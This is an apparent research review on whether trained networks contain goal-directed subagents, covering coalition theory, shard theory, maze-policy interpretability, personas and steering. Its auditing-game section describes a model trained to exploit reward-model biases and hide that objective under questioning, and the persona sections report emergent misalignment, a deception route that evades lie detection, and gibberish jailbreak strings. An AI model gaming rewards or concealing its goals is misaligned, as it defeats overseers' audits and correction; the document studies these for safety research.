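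This makes it a strange test for the subagents that safety researchers worry about. A harmful subagent that the rest of the network suppresses nearly all the time would lose badly by this measure but still be present. In economics, members who lose have a reason to leave a coalition, but a part of a frozen network can't leave. Lee and colleagues allow coalitions in which some members lose. They treat unanimity as a condition for stability but don't show that training favours networks that satisfy it.

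#### The parts of a part

Splitting a member into smaller members leaves the pool unchanged, provided that the parts pool to the original member and share its weight. Their welfare is another matter. Suppose we split member 1 of the chatbot, which gained 0.087 nats, into two equally weighted parts:

| | Answer | Joke | Lecture | Welfare gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | +0.087 |
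| Part that prefers jokes | 0.189 | 0.808 | 0.003 | −1.23 |
| Part that prefers answers | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.0001 | −0.15 |

Both parts lose, although together they make up the member that gained. The part that prefers jokes hardly ever gets one, and the part that prefers answers gets far more lectures than it would alone. Lee and colleagues prove that any member of a strictly unanimous coalition can be split so that at least one of the parts loses. But identical copies of a member each gain exactly what it gained, and parts that differ from it only slightly still gain.

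This is a problem for a theory that is meant to work at every scale. A researcher could find two subagents that both benefit from their coalition, look inside one of them, and find parts that don't. Whether the network is a harmonious coalition would then depend on where the researcher stopped dividing.

### Many divisions of the same output

Lee and colleagues' proof that any distribution without zeros can be split also provides a recipe. For two equally weighted members, choose almost any distribution as the second member and compute the first as

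P₁(o) ∝ P(o)² / P₂(o)

where ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a network gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both of these pairs reproduce them:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First pair, member 1 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| First pair, member 2 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Second pair, member 1 | 0.767 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
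| Second pair, member 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Member 2 slightly prefers word 2 in the first pair, but in the second pair it prefers word 3, which the network outputs least often. There are infinitely many other pairs, because each choice of second member gives a different one.

Lee and colleagues prove that one can choose any members in advance, as long as each gives every output a nonzero probability, and then add two or more others so that the whole coalition reproduces the network's output. One can therefore write any chatbot's output as a coalition with a member that favors insults and others that cancel it out, even if the chatbot has no tendency to insult people.

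#### What unanimity rules out

Requiring every member to gain excludes some of these divisions. The first pair above fails because its members lose about 0.228 and 0.003 nats. The requirement also excludes every division of a network that gives all words the same probability, such as the earlier ones into pro-red and anti-red or pro-green and anti-green members. Lee and colleagues prove that no member can gain from a uniform pool.

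They also show that, in general, the members can't all gain if each is nearly a copy of the whole network, because for very small differences their weighted gains and losses cancel out. This rules out forming a unanimous coalition simply by copying the network and changing each copy slightly.

Even so, some networks have infinitely many divisions that satisfy unanimity. Lee and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their proof that the welfare gap is continuous, meaning that small changes in a member produce only small changes in its gap. The chatbot's two members each gain 0.087 nats. If member 2 is changed slightly, the recipe gives a slightly different member 1 that keeps the pool exactly the same. If the changes are small enough, both members must still gain.

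For example, member 2 could become (0.72, 0.001, 0.279). Member 1 is then about (0.694, 0.305, 0.001), and they gain about 0.094 and 0.087 nats. One could reasonably call this the same division with slightly different numbers. But other unanimous divisions of a single output differ much more. Suppose the chatbot can also write a poem or refuse to respond:

| | Answer | Joke | Poem | Lecture | Refusal |
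| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 95.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Playful member | 70% | 14.95% | 14.95% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Stern member | 70% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 14.95% | 14.95% |
| Brief member | 70% | 14.95% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 14.95% |
| Long-winded member | 70% | 0.05% | 14.95% | 14.95% | 0.05% |

Pooling the playful and stern members gives the whole network's output, and so does pooling the brief and long-winded ones. Each of the four members gains about 0.26 nats. The output and the unanimity condition together therefore can't determine whether the chatbot's inner conflict is about tone or length. Choosing between the two divisions takes another kind of evidence, as does choosing between circuits that explain a network equally well.

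Some of that evidence could come from the same network's behaviour in other situations. The theory deals with one distribution at a time, which for a language model is the distribution over the next word after a particular text. It does not require the coalition to have the same members after different texts. A subagent with a lasting goal should influence the output in a consistent direction across many texts, and a theory that required this would probably allow fewer divisions. Such a theory would need a rule for how one goal produces different probabilities in different situations.

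### The Waluigi theorem

The Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games, is that training a language model to behave well can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, for example through role-play. Lee and colleagues apply their theory to this effect, proposing that strengthening a benevolent member, Luigi, also strengthens an opposing one, Waluigi.

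Each member's profile is its log-probabilities, shifted so that their average under the whole network is zero. When the members' weights change slightly, the network's log-probabilities change by approximately the sum of these profiles, each multiplied by the change in that member's weight. A member opposes Luigi if it tends to favour the outcomes that Luigi disfavours.

The crucial assumption is that the network's overall behaviour stays close to the original. If Luigi gets more weight and the output hardly changes, something else must offset the increase.

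Suppose Luigi favours helpful replies, Waluigi favours hostile ones equally strongly, and a third member has no preference. Their weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the network leans towards helpfulness by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training then raises Luigi's weight to 0.4. If the lean may rise by at most 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise to at least 0.18, which leaves at most 0.42 for the neutral member.

The neutral member is essential here. Lee and colleagues also state a simpler version of the theorem in which Waluigi is the only opposing member and no other member loses weight. Luigi and Waluigi then can't both gain weight, because the weights must sum to one. The conclusion that Waluigi must grow is true only because no such change is possible. The simpler version works if neutral members may lose weight, as in the example.

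In the general version, reducing another benevolent member's weight can also compensate for an increase in Luigi's. Suppose the network has a second benevolent member with the same preferences as Luigi. Moving 0.1 of weight from that member to Luigi leaves the output unchanged without changing Waluigi's weight. So the theorem doesn't show that strengthening one benevolent member always strengthens a hostile one.

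The assumption that the output stays close to the original is also questionable for safety training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, to preserve its abilities, but they also want it to become less hostile. If the output can change enough in that direction, no Waluigi's weight has to increase. The theorem also assumes that only the members' weights change, whereas real training could change the members too.

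Even when Waluigi's weight rises, the network as a whole is about as helpful as before. To explain why hostile behaviour becomes easier to elicit, one would also have to show that a prompt can strengthen Waluigi more than it strengthens Luigi.

#### Bringing out Waluigi in order to suppress it

In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a harmful outcome more than strengthening Luigi alone does, for the same small overall change in behaviour. One can adjust the network only in the directions given by the members' profiles, and bringing out Waluigi adds a new direction.

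The largest possible reduction in a harmful outcome's probability is approximately the size of the allowed change multiplied by a score for how well the available directions match that outcome. The scores of independent directions combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a harmful outcome has a probability of 10%, the allowed change is 0.1, and the existing directions score 0.15. The probability can then fall by about 1.5 percentage points. If Waluigi adds an independent direction that scores 0.2, the total score is √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25, and the probability can fall by about 2.5 points.

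But the formula squares the new direction's score, so a new benevolent member that opposes the harmful outcome would help just as much as a malevolent one that favours it, if their scores were the same size. The theorem is better evidence for having more ways to adjust a network than for bringing out a malevolent member, which could be dangerous if its suppression later failed.

Lee and colleagues call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names because the members of a coalition need not match anything identifiable inside the network. To apply the theorems to a real model, a researcher would first have to find a component that acts like Luigi, change its strength, and check whether an opposing component responds as predicted.

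## Several goals inside one trained policy

A researcher looking for components like Luigi and Waluigi might do better to start with a small network whose goals show up in how it moves around a maze. Even there, it is easy to confuse representing a goal, tending to behave in ways that serve it, and containing a part that pursues it. A railway timetable represents a train's destination. The train tends to go there, but it stops if a tree has fallen across the track. A passenger who then gets off and catches a bus is pursuing the destination. A part of the network would be a subagent only if, like the passenger, it found another way to reach the goal when the usual one was blocked.

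### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that reinforcement learning tends to produce several goals that depend on the situation, not a single goal that matches the reward. Their theory, shard theory, covers human values as well as neural networks. It has three main premises:

1. Reinforcement: a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a baby sees a pouch of juice, reaches for it and enjoys the drink, the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice. This is different from acquiring a desire for reward as such.
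2. Context: each of the resulting influences, called shards, is active only in some situations. The baby's juice shard has a strong effect when juice is in sight and little effect at bedtime.
3. Competition: several shards can be active at once, and what the system does depends on their relative strength.

LawrenceC's 2022 summary of the theory, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, describes the competition as shards making "bids" to a planner. The juice shard might bring a memory of juice to the baby's attention because doing so has led to juice-drinking plans in the past. In this account, shards don't plan or search by default. If drawing attention to a pouch has never led to juice before, the juice shard is no more likely to do that than anything else, whereas an agent that wanted juice might try it anyway.

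LessWrong's overview page *Shard Theory* goes further and suggests that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to be modelled as negotiating with each other. So shard theory holds that several context-dependent influences shape behaviour, but only some versions treat them as subagents. The difference is partly about wording. A commenter on LawrenceC's summary, who had written about subagents in the human mind, said that many of those were also just habits. LawrenceC found the phrase "habitual subagents" odd because "agent" implies some goal-directedness, and the commenter admitted drifting towards words like "parts".

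It is also unclear what a shard physically is, such as how many neurons it involves and whether these stay the same during training. One could define a shard as a group of pieces of the network's weights that similar rewards have strengthened, where the pieces are like those of Bushnaq and colleagues. This would make the theory easier to test, but would require deciding which rewards count as similar.

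The premise about reinforcement is the most disputed. LawrenceC argues that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer substitutes for the reward will match it everywhere, so training should increasingly favour systems that aim at the reward itself. In the comments, Turner replies that training can reinforce only what a system actually does. For example, if AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 precise actions, using the glitch would maximise reward. But the program would practically never stumble on the glitch, so training wouldn't teach the program to use it. This reply is convincing about rare glitches, but less so about rewards that a system gets all the time.

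### Would training favour subagents?

Some arguments aim to show that training would favour separate parts with their own goals, whether or not shard theory is right.

One argument that a trained policy might contain several goals concerns speed. An animal that meets a predator has to fight or flee, and the better choice may depend on the predator's strength, which becomes clear only at the last moment. If the animal has no time to plan after that, it helps to have prepared both plans in parallel. A network with a fixed number of layers could face the same problem. One could test this by giving a network the deciding information only in its last layer and checking whether the earlier layers split into two planners. The argument works only if each plan is hard enough to need a planner and the two plans share little computation.

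Training might also find several small circuits more easily than one large one if they need fewer weights in total. Suppose that four goals each need a circuit of 10 weights, that a single circuit serving all four would need 50, and that each weight has a one-in-two chance of starting out suitable. The four small circuits need 40 suitable weights in total, so they are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as the large one to appear by chance.

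But these numbers hold only if the small circuits have nothing in common. If eight of the ten weights in each circuit work out where the walls are in the same way, the network can keep one copy of those eight. It then needs only 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 weights: one shared navigation circuit and four small goal-specific attachments, none of which could pursue a goal by itself.

Another argument for separate parts is that they limit interference. An animal always needs food but only sometimes meets predators. Separate systems for eating and hiding may be easier to learn than one system that balances both, and damage to one would leave the other working. This is a good reason to expect modules, but they need not be subagents, since a module for hiding could be a fixed reflex.

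Turner's reply about AlphaStar also applies to all of these arguments. Even if subagents would be useful, training can only produce them through small changes that each reduce the error.

Sceptics expect advanced AI systems to have parts with different abilities and tendencies, but doubt that calling the parts agents will help predict their behaviour. Limited attention also explains inner conflict more simply than subagents do. People can't consider every aspect of a possible future at once, so a holiday can seem attractive when someone thinks about the beach and unattractive when they think about the cost. A single planner with limited attention would have this conflict without containing a beach-loving subagent and a thrifty one.

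### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, looks for competing goals in a network of 3.5 million weights that steers a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching cheese that was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right.

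Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be wrong 28.6% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was wrong 17.6% of the time. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if the cheese was close to the fork or the corner.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the predictions even when the model included the number of steps. If the network were simply planning the quickest route to the cheese, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues therefore think that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, as shard theory would predict. But the effect is small, since leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%.

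The way the tendencies depend on training is better evidence for shard theory. The researchers who trained this network had also trained 14 others, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size. When the region was one or two squares wide, the networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. When it was larger, going to the corner was not enough to find the cheese, and a separate tendency to seek cheese appeared. The tendency to head for the corner survived, although it did not earn the reward by itself. The premise about reinforcement explains this well, because heading for the corner had been a useful part of nearly every successful run.

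The behaviour doesn't show that there are two agents. Suppose the network gives the route to the cheese a score of 10 minus its length in steps, and the route to the corner a score of 4. The mouse then goes for the cheese whenever it is fewer than 6 steps away. We could describe this as a cheese shard that weakens with distance and competes with a steady corner shard, or equally well as a single agent that likes both places and dislikes long walks to the cheese.

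### Editing the network's view of the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which high values mark the position of the cheese. They then overwrote these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Because the move sometimes changed even when the cheese position didn't, the channels must also carry some other information.

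Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though it was much harder to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the top right. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695.

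These scores mean that the mouse rarely walks straight to a distant target. On a ten-step path, the probability is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, for a score of 0.647 and about 2.6% for a score of 0.695. This is a strict standard, because a single detour counts as a failure. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

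Another kind of edit used the "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. A similar "corner vector" was the difference between its activations on a maze and on a version with a path further into the top-right corner.

| Edit | Effect on the mouse |
| --- | --- |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to go for the cheese |
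| Add the corner vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the corner vector | Both effects at once |

Mini and colleagues could suppress cheese-seeking while leaving corner-seeking intact, but they could not do the reverse. This is only half of a double dissociation, which is not enough to conclude that the network contains a separable cheese-seeker and corner-seeker.

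Subtracting the cheese vector also usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Both results suggest that the vector mostly encodes where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. If so, subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the policy but leaves that goal in place. Similarly, raising one activation in a cheese channel is like placing a decoy in the maze.

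A location signal could be part of a larger cheese-seeking circuit, since any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivations. To establish this, someone would have to find the rest of the circuit and show that it doesn't also contribute to corner-seeking.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the network's last convolutional layer correspond to moving up, down, left or right. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. The tendencies to go to the cheese and to go to the top right therefore seem to use the same channels for steering.

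The maze network clearly represents the cheese's position and has tendencies that serve two goals, but the experiments do not isolate a part that pursues either goal. The Sokoban network's channels come closer to being such a part because they hold a plan, not just a location.

### Four targets, one set of channels

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with more targets. The player has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. If each target had its own subagent, we might expect to find separate channels for each target.

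The network uses the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activation. When each target was placed in turn at the end of the same corridor, the patterns of activity over time were nearly identical (average correlation 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next) but shifted up or down from one target to another. A sparse dictionary, which might have separated four overlapping signals, did not find distinct directions for the targets.

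The thesis project then removed the locks, so that the player could go straight to any target. The player still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Strongly negative activations probably mark places the player still has to visit and fade as it collects the keys, so raising all the activations would make the game look further along than it is.

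A network that responds to one number in this way looks more like a single navigator with one adjustable setting than a group of competing agents. But the evidence comes mainly from one training snapshot of one small network, and the large shifts produce activations that don't occur in normal play. The targets are also stages of a single task, so training was less likely to produce separate parts than it would be with goals that conflict.

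### A language model on a grid

Game-playing networks learn one task from rewards, but a language model can receive a new goal in its prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines how GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, pursues a goal given this way. The model receives a grid as text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and chooses one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and in layout from no obstacles to a full maze.

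The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence of a general tendency to reach the goal.

Other grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, but these moves made up only about 2% of all its moves. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

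The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Such an association would resemble a shard, although the model could have learned it from reading about games rather than from rewards. But the prompt for these grids also explained how to pick up keys and told the model that it needed one to open a door, so the model may have been following irrelevant instructions.

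#### Reading the goal and the plan

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A non-linear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the actual goal. So the activations contain the goal's approximate location, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier could not identify a network's task from its raw weights.

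The researchers used another probe to try to predict the model's next moves all at once. The model writes out some reasoning before each move, and the results depended on when the researchers recorded the activations.

| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of the squares | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
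| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% of the time | Less often |

Guessing moves at random would get the next move right 25% of the time and the next five right only 0.1% of the time. The 7.3% result is weaker evidence of a plan than this comparison suggests, because paths through a grid aren't random. If each move had a 70% chance of repeating the one before, guessing the same direction five times would get all five moves right 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of the time. The result for the next move is much better evidence than the result for longer plans.

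The study also compares the model's moves with the reconstructed grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but overall, slightly more moves were correct on the real grid (86.9% on average) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%). One would expect the opposite if the probe had recovered exactly what the model acts on.

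The most important result for subagents is that changing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move. In 456 attempts, the researchers replaced one layer's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the player was in a different place. Replacing activations in all layers at once did change the move. One likely reason is that later layers can read the goal's position from the text again, so changing one copy has little effect. Whatever the reason, the probes found information about the goal in places where editing it had no effect, so they did not find a part that controls the pursuit of the goal.

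Even a successful edit would not have been enough to separate the goal's location from whatever makes the model approach it, because a model told to stay away from the goal square would still need to represent where the square was. Comparing a prompt to approach the square with a prompt to avoid it would help to separate the two.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

In all these networks, researchers had to infer the goals. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this by training a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

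The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned from invented documents describing 52 such biases, for example a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. It learned to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of this stage.
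3. It learned not to reveal the objective under questioning.

Afterwards, the model also exploited the five biases that the second stage had left out. The documents had described them, so the model seems to have combined that information with a general tendency to do what reward models score highly. This is much closer to pursuing a goal than to following a list of separate habits. The model also hid the objective well, and automated questioning almost never got it to reveal it.

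Sheshadri and colleagues then searched the model's activations with a sparse dictionary that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 most active directions at the start of the model's answers, they found one that was active on the words where the model exploited a bias. These included needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote, which have little else in common. The direction was also active on the invented documents.

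They take this as a sign that the model has learned a common mechanism for these behaviours. But the evidence so far is correlational, so the direction might drive the behaviour or only indicate that one of the biases is relevant. In the original Llama, the direction responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so it isn't specific to the objective. Ablating it would be informative if that stopped the model from exploiting any of the biases, including the five from outside the second stage, and left its other abilities intact. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding this direction would have helped an investigator discover the objective.

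In another sense, the objective is completely separable. Sheshadri and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained an add-on at each stage, so the final model is the original plus three sets of changes. Subtracting all three restores the original Llama, which lacks the objective, while subtracting only the last leaves a model that still has the objective but confesses to it.

This separation reflects how the model was trained, though, not how the finished model works. The add-ons cannot do anything without Llama's knowledge of language, films and other subjects. They look more like a change to one agent's objective than like a second agent. Also, someone investigating an ordinary model would not know which part of its training to subtract.

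*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds 56 planted cases, each a model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. In such cases, researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not how the model does it, so they can't check whether a proposed subagent is there. A better test would be to train one model on two conflicting objectives, using a separate add-on for each, and a second model on both objectives using a single add-on. A method that found two subagents equally often in both models would probably be detecting the two tendencies rather than two separate parts.

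## Personas in language models as candidate subagents

A language model's personas are candidate subagents that nobody had to plant. The same model can write as a patient doctor, a pirate or a villain, and each of these characters seems to have goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, give a detailed account in *The Persona Selection Model* of where these personas come from and how much of a model's behaviour they explain.

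### The persona selection model

A language model first learns to predict text from books, websites and other documents, a stage called pretraining. Predicting text about people takes some grasp of what they want. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of both characters' aims. Training on huge numbers of documents enables the model to simulate a wide variety of characters.

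Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. According to the persona selection model, this post-training mostly refines one of the characters, the Assistant, which users then interact with. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it, much as one distinguishes a character from a novelist. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network.

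In one version of the idea, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a well-meaning expert and 2% to its being malicious. The expert would put an unrequested security hole in 1% of programs, and the malicious character in 50%. By Bayes' rule, training on one program with a hole raises the probability of the malicious character to (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 51%. A second program raises it to 98%. The model should then also be malicious in conversations unrelated to programming.

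Something like this does happen. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, meaning that they briefly trained it on this one kind of example, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite several related results:

- A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.
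- When the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.
- A model that read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did so when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of this.

The first result about insecure code is weaker support than it seems for the persona selection model, which could also have accommodated the opposite result. Suppose the language model had also considered a kind but careless programmer, with an initial probability of 20%, who leaves security holes in half of all programs. This character would stay ten times as probable as the malicious one however many insecure programs the language model trained on, so it should become sloppy rather than evil. The persona selection model has less room to accommodate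 the opposite result for bird names, because few modern writers use archaic ones.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that the Assistant seems to have borrowed from characters in the pretraining text. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AI in stories.

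Evidence from inside models suggests that they reuse the same representations for the Assistant and for other characters. Sparse dictionaries built for a model before post-training usually still work well afterwards. Some features (directions in these dictionaries) are active on text in which humans are sycophantic or secretive, and adding them to the model's activations makes the Assistant behave the same way. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

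#### Evidence that fits less well

Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any plausible character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Near-gibberish strings can get a model to comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why they would reveal anything about the Assistant's character. Some features also exist only after post-training, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

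Marks and colleagues attribute most of this to the limits of the simulation. If a novelist believes that water boils at 50°C, their characters will too. This is a sensible explanation of arithmetic mistakes, but it makes the persona selection model hard to refute, because any odd behaviour could be a failed attempt to portray the Assistant.

### Agency outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency, by which they roughly mean preferring some future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those states about. They describe a range of possible views:

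| View | What has goals | What one would expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters | All goal-directed behaviour traces back to a character |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited sense, a simple mechanism that selects them | Any stretch of text fits some character, but the selection serves another goal |
| Actor | A second human-like character who plays the Assistant | The Assistant may act out of character for recognisably human reasons |
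| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The Assistant's traits may fail to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations |

Popular drawings show the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The operating system view compares the network to a computer running a simulation with a person inside. In this view, the computer has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics do.

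On the router view, a goal could exist without belonging to any character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives the user but neither character does, so someone looking for signs of lying in the active character would find none.

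Two main arguments support the operating system end of the range. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character is probably easier than learning a new kind of agency. But networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, so agency doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give non-persona agency more opportunity to develop, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025.

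Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued as though the sentence came from a data file. This is evidence against a strong form of the shoggoth view, since an agent with stable goals would presumably pursue them outside a chat too. It isn't decisive, because such an agent might have no reason to do anything unusual with a request for a poem.

Another experiment gives slight evidence for the opposite conclusion. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. In one example, the model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The same bias appeared across 50 variants of the message, whereas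 the model before post-training usually gave each outcome about 50%.

The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired these preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the simulation of the user. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which view is right. A more informative test would be to weaken the Assistant's representation in the activations and repeat the coin flips. If the bias disappeared, it would be more likely to belong to the Assistant than to something behind it.

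None of these views makes the network consist entirely of subagents. On the operating system view, the characters are agents, but the machinery that simulates them is not. On the shoggoth view, there is an agent behind the persona, but the persona is only something that agent does.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Several groups have tried to find personas in the activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects the activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

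v = average(activations with the trait) − average(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, a technique known as steering. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training causes the change in behaviour. The vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Such a vector represents a trait that many characters could share rather than a particular character.

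In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for whole characters in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, while answering 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these averages varied most.

In all three models, the main direction runs from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The ordinary Assistant is close to the reviewer and consultant end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from that end, while on the next nine directions it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles.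 At each model's middle layer, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 to the main direction (1 would mean they point the same way).

Steering a model away from the Assistant end of the axis makes it more likely to claim to be someone else. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, but after steering it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years' experience. The axis also exists to some extent before a model is trained to be the Assistant. In models that had only been pretrained, steering towards the Assistant end produced more text in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful humans.

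Models can drift along the axis during a conversation. They stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away when discussing their own consciousness or talking with emotionally vulnerable users. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. A persona therefore looks more like a setting that each new message adjusts than a subagent that takes control and keeps it.

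#### Limiting drift

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to keep models near the Assistant, called activation capping. If h is the activations, v the assistant axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. If the model's position h · v falls to 7, the rule adds 3 units of v to bring it back to 10, but it leaves a position of 12 unchanged. Applying the rule in several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful persona, without reducing its overall performance on four tests of ability.

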